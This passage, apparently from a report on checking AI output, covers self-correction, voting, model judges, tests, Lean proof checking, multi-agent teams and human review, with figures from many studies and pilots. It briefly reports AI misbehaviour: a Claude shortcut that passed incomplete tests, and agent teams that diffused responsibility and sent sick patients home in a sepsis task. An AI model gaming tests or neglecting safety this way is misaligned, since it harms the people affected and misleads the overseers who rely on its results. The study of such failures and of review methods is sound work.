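Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a check has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check rejects 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. Of the 780 answers that pass, 60 are wrong, or 7.7%.

The same check is less worthwhile for a more accurate model. If only 2% of the answers are wrong, it rejects 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, or seven right answers for every wrong one.

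The calculation also assumes that every wrong answer is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that half of the wrong answers come from mistakes the checker shares, and that it catches only 10% of those and 70% of the rest. The table shows what remains after one check and after a second check with the same rates:

| | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Wrong, as a share of answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
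| No check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One check, no shared mistakes | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Two checks, no shared mistakes | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| One check, half the mistakes shared | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |
| Two checks, half the mistakes shared | 90 | 648 | 12.2% |

When mistakes are shared, the second check removes 30 more wrong answers but also rejects 72 right ones. A builder who measured the detection rate on another model's errors would expect 2.7% of the accepted answers to be wrong, but the actual share would be 12.2%.

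### Rereading by the same model

The easiest check to set up is to ask the model to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

Results since then are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open-weight models reconsidered their answers to school maths problems, questions about cause and effect, and yes/no questions about a passage. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on the yes/no questions.

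A false alarm does more damage here than in the invented example, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one instead of merely withholding it. If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers it makes wrong. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% because it had few right answers to lose. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose almost 14 percentage points.

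That starting score is suspiciously low, since the model usually solved such problems in Du and colleagues' tests. The second pass may have partly made up for a first prompt that produced poor answers.

The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tested five versions on the yes/no questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral version lowered it the least, while more forceful instructions to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

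Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder for them to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and an older Claude, corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to the stronger model avoiding shallow errors, which left only deep ones to correct.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models often corrected the errors within the same reply. But planted errors may be easier to detect than errors the models make themselves.

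Current open models can therefore correct themselves more often than the 2023 result suggested, but many still do worse after reviewing their answers. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Fresh questions without the draft

A model that rereads its draft may simply copy the mistakes in it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to reduce this. As *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes the method, it has four steps:

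1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It uses the results to write a final answer.

If a draft biography says someone was born in Lyon, for example, a verification question would ask where that person was born. Models answered such narrow questions more accurately than the original broad question. In the "factored" version of the method, the model can't see its draft while answering the verification questions, so it copied fewer false statements from it.

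Chain-of-verification does not remove all hallucinations, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. Hiding the draft removes only one source of shared error, because the same model still answers the verification questions. If it learned the wrong birthplace in training, it will probably give the same one twice. The paper suggests letting the model look up the answers, which would make the check more independent.

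### Votes among samples

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the harness asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This removes errors that the model makes only occasionally. But if the model is right in 40% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 45%, adding more votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

Majority voting often discards right answers that the model has produced. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that majority voting with Llama 3 8B stays near 43% accuracy on a set of competition maths problems, even though the model's samples include at least one right answer for 98% of them. The vote therefore discarded an available right answer on more than half of the problems.

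Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or options. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) notes that voting works poorly when the range of possible answers is large or ambiguous, and instead weights each vote by a verifier's score. Xia and colleagues used a cruder form of the same idea when they discarded a search agent's low-confidence runs.

### A second model as judge

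A second model used as a checker has been trained differently, but perhaps not very differently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together.

These figures probably exaggerate how many mistakes the models share. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither had a false belief. Some of the correlation must come from events that were hard to foresee.

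*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two decision models, including Jev, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort, and each vendor's more expensive models did no better. Some of these may be debatable judgments rather than errors, since the human graders they were checked against did not always agree with one another.

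*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested when a judge is worth its cost on questions about videos. The judge helped only when it was clearly stronger than the model that wrote the answers, came from a different model family, and had candidate answers that left room to improve on the vote. In some cases, having the stronger model answer the question itself was better and cheaper.

How the harness uses a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of checking solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition. In one, the model judged the whole solution up to 64 times. In the other, it split the solution into parts, proposed specific errors and judged whether each one was real. Both methods were allowed to reject at most 5% of correct solutions and use about 128,000 tokens per solution.

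Repeated verdicts caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions, while the search for specific errors caught 86.2%, or 94.8% with additional training for the step that judges proposed errors. Out of 200 wrong answers, repeated verdicts would miss about 117 and the search without additional training would miss about 28. Many verdicts on the same question repeat the same oversight, whereas a list of possible errors makes the model look in different places. The researchers used these results to pick the best setting for each method, so the rates will probably be somewhat lower on new problems.

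### Tests and rules

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It doesn't depend on the model's beliefs unless the model also wrote the test, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include. In Sofroniew and colleagues' adding task, Claude's shortcut passed because the tests didn't include a case that would have exposed it.

Outside programming, ordinary code can check parts of an answer. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, built such a checker for questions about company accounts. It confirms that the cited passage exists, that each number comes from it, that the arithmetic is right, and that the units, company and period match the question. Because the checker does not have the correct answer, a model could pass by correctly dividing this year's profit by sales when the question asked for growth.

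### Proof checking and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks. Until recently, writing proofs in Lean took so much specialist work that few researchers did it for their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how AI has changed that and links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

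On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs and some to correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

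None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak statistical evidence for proof checking, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and 55% of the papers had no code, so the mistake was more likely than not to fall among those anyway. The better argument is that Lean, by design, catches sign errors that break a proof.

Lean can't check whether the statement is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will pass because it is false, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement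 that is accidentally weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

Readers who see "checked in Lean" still need to find out which statements were checked, because the code may leave out the main theorem. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

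This can be a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library, and an error in any of them could change its meaning. Somebody also has to run the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. The code compiled on a machine that Anthropic then lent, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

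Lean's core has also had a bug that could let a false proof through. Comparator, a tool for Lean, has an option to run a second, separately written proof checker, which reduces this risk. According to Comparator's documentation, the user supplies one file with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of the axioms the proof may assume. A person can then concentrate on reading the statement.

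### Checking or a longer first attempt

Any check that uses a model costs tokens that could have gone into the answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal cost. If a harness draws *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, and a check is *λ* times as long as a solution, the cost in solutions is

*C* = *S*(1 + *λV*)

In the main experiment, checks were twice as long as solutions. Checking one solution 32 times therefore takes as much compute as generating 64 more solutions, which the harness could have put to a vote.

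Voting was more accurate than checking when computation was limited. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths, checking needed eight times as much computation to match the vote's accuracy and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. The vote stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checks became the better use of computation only beyond that point. Checks helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is more often in the minority.

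QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed four times the computation to do as well on AIME problems with checks as without them, and 16 times to gain 2.5%, which is less than one problem in 30. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of both solutions and checks as the computing budget grows, with solutions increasing 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares checking an answer with allowing a longer first attempt. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had up to 4,096 tokens to solve each maths problem. It then had to devise at least two checks of its answer, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem another way, and change the answer only if a check failed. In a selective version, a small program chose which answers to check. For comparison, the model also made a single attempt with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

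| | Competition maths: accuracy | Tokens per problem | School maths: accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Short attempt, always checked | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Short attempt, checked selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| Longer attempt, no check | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

The longer attempt was about as accurate as the best checking method and used 28% fewer tokens on competition maths. Much of the apparent success of checking came from the model finishing work that the limit had interrupted.

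Only 38 of the 1,319 short attempts at school maths problems hit the limit. Checking raised the number of right answers among those 38 from 6 to 20 but lowered it by 14 among the attempts that had finished, so it gained nothing overall. A simple rule based on signs such as whether an attempt had finished was almost as good as a trained model for selecting which attempts to check.

On common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. A vote among five samples raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as much compute as one attempt.

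Nolasque and colleagues looked for the smallest budget at which checking improves accuracy. They compared a single call to GPT-5.4 mini with a longer procedure that planned a search, wrote one or more candidate answers, ran the checker and sometimes made repairs. Budgets ran from 250 to 42,000 tokens, with each input token counted as about a sixth of an output token to reflect its price. At 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% of the questions right and the longer procedure got 0.1%, because planning had used up the budget. At 1,500 tokens, the longer procedure got 24% right and the single call 20.6%. The longer procedure stayed 3 to 5 percentage points ahead at every larger budget.

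They present this as the point at which planning and verification become worth the tokens they use. But at 1,500 tokens the procedure could write only one candidate and make no repairs, so there was nothing to replace an answer the checker rejected. The gain at that budget must have come from planning the search. The lead barely grew at budgets that allowed extra candidates and repairs, which suggests that checking added little. The single call was also limited to writing 256 tokens at every budget, so the comparison did not test a longer first attempt.

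*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* concludes that no fixed split of the token budget works everywhere, because the best split depends on the budget's size, the models and the verifier. The other studies still suggest an order for allocating tokens. The first attempt should get enough to finish, since unfinished answers take the most tokens to check. After that, a few votes usually help more than a model's verdicts. Reserving tokens for a judge makes sense when more votes have stopped helping, the problems are hard and the judge is better than the model that wrote the answer. Running tests uses hardly any tokens, so a harness with good tests should always reserve enough of the budget for one repair.

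### Who is responsible for the check

Harnesses increasingly divide a job among several agents, which could check one another's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams are as careful as a single agent. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

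The agents could not meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a project manager split it among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts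 how well it will work in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added checks to the team:

- **Review.** Each coder needed approval from a reviewer, another coder or the manager before finishing a module. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Group chat.** All nine agents could raise problems with one another. It helped some models on the sepsis task, but not reliably.
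- **Safety lead.** The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. This helped on most models.
- **Safety lead and document.** The manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. This was the most reliable arrangement, and on the sepsis task it brought every model back to about the level of a single agent.

The failures came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. A model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. This is a correlation, and on the news task these behaviours clearly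 explained the gap for only one model.

Mutual review fails here because a reviewer can only catch errors in what it looks at, a limit the detection-rate formula leaves out. Each module may work as specified while the complete program sends sick patients home. The safety lead had a reason to run the whole program and the authority to fix it.

The study used only Claude models, and its teams had to choose between two goals rather than find a right answer. It therefore does not show that a designated checker would catch more factual or mathematical errors. It does suggest that a builder who adds reviewers to a team should also designate one agent or person to test the finished product.

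## Human review when reviewers are also short of time

A person may catch errors that automatic checks miss, but reviewers have limited time. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, or some 130,000 words an hour, which is more than most people can read in a working day. Whoever sets up the review has to decide which outputs a person sees, when, and for how long.

### Where to put the reviewer

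Approval before action means that nothing happens until a person agrees. It is the only design that can stop every error before it does harm. But each output has to wait its turn, so the design can't meet a deadline of a few seconds, and the system can release only as many outputs a day as people can approve. With review afterwards, each output takes effect before anyone checks it. This works for a database entry, which people can correct, but not for an email that has already gone out.

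In sampling, a reviewer checks a random share of the outputs. Most errors get through, but the reviewer can estimate how common they are. In escalation, the reviewer checks only the cases that the model or a verifier flags, based on the confidence signals and automatic checks covered earlier.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system in which a person reviews every page the model transcribes, but the model's token probabilities determine how much review each page needs. When every field on a page had to meet a threshold of about 0.99, 54.5% of pages passed, with 99.2% accuracy. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on the remaining pages.

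### What a hundred reviews can catch

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer has 400 minutes and needs 4 minutes per output, which allows 100 reviews. The reviewer notices 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. The number of errors caught depends heavily on which 100 they are:

| Outputs reviewed | Wrong among them | Caught | Reviewing time per error caught |
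|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 5 | 4 | 100 minutes |
| 100 with the lowest confidence | 25 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 80 with the lowest confidence, 20 at random from the rest | about 23 | about 18 | 22 minutes |

The reviewer could also hurry, checking 200 outputs a day at 2 minutes each. If the outputs are in random order, this catches more errors as long as the reviewer still notices over 40% of them. If the least confident outputs come first and the second 100 contain only 10 errors, the reviewer has to notice more than 20 of the 35 errors in all 200 outputs, or 57%, for hurrying to catch more. Hurrying therefore helps less when the harness already puts the most doubtful cases first.

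Escalation can also overload the reviewer. If a reviewer can check 100 outputs a day and the harness flags 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches two and a half days' work by the end of a five-day week. Overload is most likely when the model is also short of time or tokens, because more of its answers will be doubtful. The builder needs a fallback for cases that nobody reaches in time, or the harness will either hold them indefinitely or release them unread.

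### Mistakes the model is sure of

In the example, 25 of the 50 wrong outputs have high confidence. A reviewer who sees only the 100 doubtful outputs never sees those 25, so even a perfect reviewer would catch at most half of the errors.

*Pinocchio* (2026) reports numerous cases in which a model gave a wrong answer with 100% stated confidence, while a separately trained estimator put the chance that the answer was right below 1%. A harness that used stated confidence to decide what to escalate would have released these answers, while one that used the estimator would have sent them to a human reviewer. However, these cases don't show how many wrong answers both the model and the estimator would rate highly.

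The 20 random reviews in the last row of the table guard against this. With them, the reviewer catches about 18 errors a day instead of 20, but over 20 working days also checks 400 outputs that the harness classified as safe. About 12 of those will be wrong, and the reviewer will notice about 10. Without the random reviews, the builder would not learn of these errors until someone complained.

### Automation bias

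The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer notices 80% of errors however the output looks. But people who check a machine's work often do worse than they would alone because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not point out.

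*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. No real AI system was involved, so the figures measure trust in supposed AI advice, not the results of using a particular product.

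Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. About 70% did. Physicians whose version of GPT-4o's answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those whose version had none.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a common office task, checking details that an AI system has extracted from a document. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers about three science articles, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates:

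| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in errors caught are far too large for that. At these speeds, a reviewer with AI explanations would catch about 17 errors an hour, no more than a reviewer with the full article, despite checking nearly twice as many answers. A reviewer with the three paragraphs would catch about 26.

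The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage, however. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that model to justify the answer, which it usually did even when the answer was wrong. A model told to look for errors might have helped more. When answers summarised several parts of an article, people tended to do better with the full text than with the paragraphs.

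### Showing reviewers the doubt

If reviewers trust the output too much, one remedy is to show them how uncertain the model is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, none in medical jobs, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that gave wrong answers to half of them. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each uncertain word.

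None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% with no display and 61.7% to 64.8% with one. Shading increased how often people agreed with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. With scores for each step, people opened the model's links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7% and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The scores were a poor substitute because they came from the model that had written the answers, and the researchers note that such scores are often overconfident.

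A warning from other models worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three models from different families. This group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

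The trial can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure made the difference, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than mistakes a model made itself. But the result makes sense, because a second opinion on where to look helps a reviewer more than hearing the author's opinion again.

The layout of the review screen can also affect how many mistakes reviewers correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A screen with an "approve" button but a form requiring written reasons for every rejection would have the same flaw. *Trusting the Tool* also cites earlier research in which people relied less on the machine if they had to decide before seeing its answer. Deciding first takes more time because the reviewer has to do the task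 as well as check the machine's answer.

### Reviewers in a hurry

There is little direct evidence on time pressure, and the clearest numbers come from image analysis, not language models. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

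Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, and the share was about the same with and without time pressure. But when experts gave in to bad advice, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The 7% understates how often people follow bad advice, because the total includes assessments where the advice was good. The paper gives only descriptive figures because too little data remained for a reliable statistical test.

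*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of studies on older kinds of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot on their minds. A reviewer with a queue of 150 flagged cases is in that position.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI system to issue new acne prescriptions. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

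If each patient gets one prescription and a share *p* of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that *n* of them include at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes that the physician recognises every error:

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | At least one error in the first 100 | At least one error in the next 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% |

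Having a physician approve the first 100 prescriptions protects those patients and can reveal a system that often goes wrong. But if 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the first 100 would contain no errors more than a third of the time, and a physician who noticed only half of the errors would find none about 60% of the time. The reviews up to the 500th patient would almost certainly reveal a 1% error rate, but only after the patient has received the prescription. Even 500 prescriptions without an error would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients.

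The weekly sample can show whether the system is getting worse. Suppose it issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20, and a software update raises the error rate to 5%. The physician has a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks, by which time about 30 patients have received a wrong prescription. If an error affects only one patient, the sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it.

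Physicians may also come to trust the software more during the pilot. The mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a long run of good prescriptions could do the same. In any of the three stages, a physician who sees only the information the software collected may not notice that it failed to ask an important question.

In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Checking each class separately makes it harder to miss mistakes with rarer drugs among good results with common ones. Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At that rate, 250 renewals would produce two or three disagreements, and someone would still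 have to find out whether the system or the physician was right in each.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the renewal pilot, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended immediately, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, so the company has a reason to look for errors beyond the required reviews.

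### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and checking whether a cited case exists usually takes a few minutes in a legal database. Invented citations still reach judges in large numbers. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. On 12 October 2026, the company Vaquill (2026) quoted the list's total as 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

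According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that. More people now use AI and more judges look for invented cases, so the growth does not show that any given filing has become less reliable. The list also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

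Professionals make this mistake as well as people who represent themselves. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case, apparently from an AI response to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report. Being caught once does not always lead to better checking. In *ai hallucinations*, a page of posts on Techdirt, Masnick reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it.

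The duty to review was clear in these cases and the check was easy, but no step in the process made anyone do it. Software could look up every citation in a database before a filing goes out and hold back any it can't find. A lawyer would then have more time for the harder question of whether a real case supports the argument.

### Scientists with more ideas than tests

Scientists may also run short of time to check AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, expects a wave of AI-generated ideas and calls validating them the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Testing a hypothesis may take weeks in a laboratory, so hiring more people to read the output would not be enough.

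A longer list of untested hypotheses is not a problem in itself if scientists test the best ones first. It also would not mean that they check their results less carefully.

### More review, or a formality

Part of the case for more review is evidence that people do better at their own jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinic trial in which software could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But the trial included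 no planted errors, so it can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

Careful review can also use up the time that AI was supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. A manager who expects large savings may therefore push reviewers to approve faster, until they approve outputs they haven't read. This is worse than no review if it leads others to skip their own checks.

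As models improve, reviewers need more time to find each error because errors are rarer. In the invented example, random review takes 100 minutes to catch one error when 5% of outputs are wrong. When only 0.5% are wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours, and the reviewer sees 199 good outputs for every bad one. That may be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for routine emails. For low-stakes work, reviewing a small random sample plus escalated cases is a better use of reviewers' time.

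An employer can use the experiments' method to check whether its review has become a formality. It can slip a few outputs with known errors into the queue, count how many the reviewers reject, and remove them all before they take effect. An approval rate of 99% doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors, because an excellent model or an inattentive reviewer would produce the same rate.
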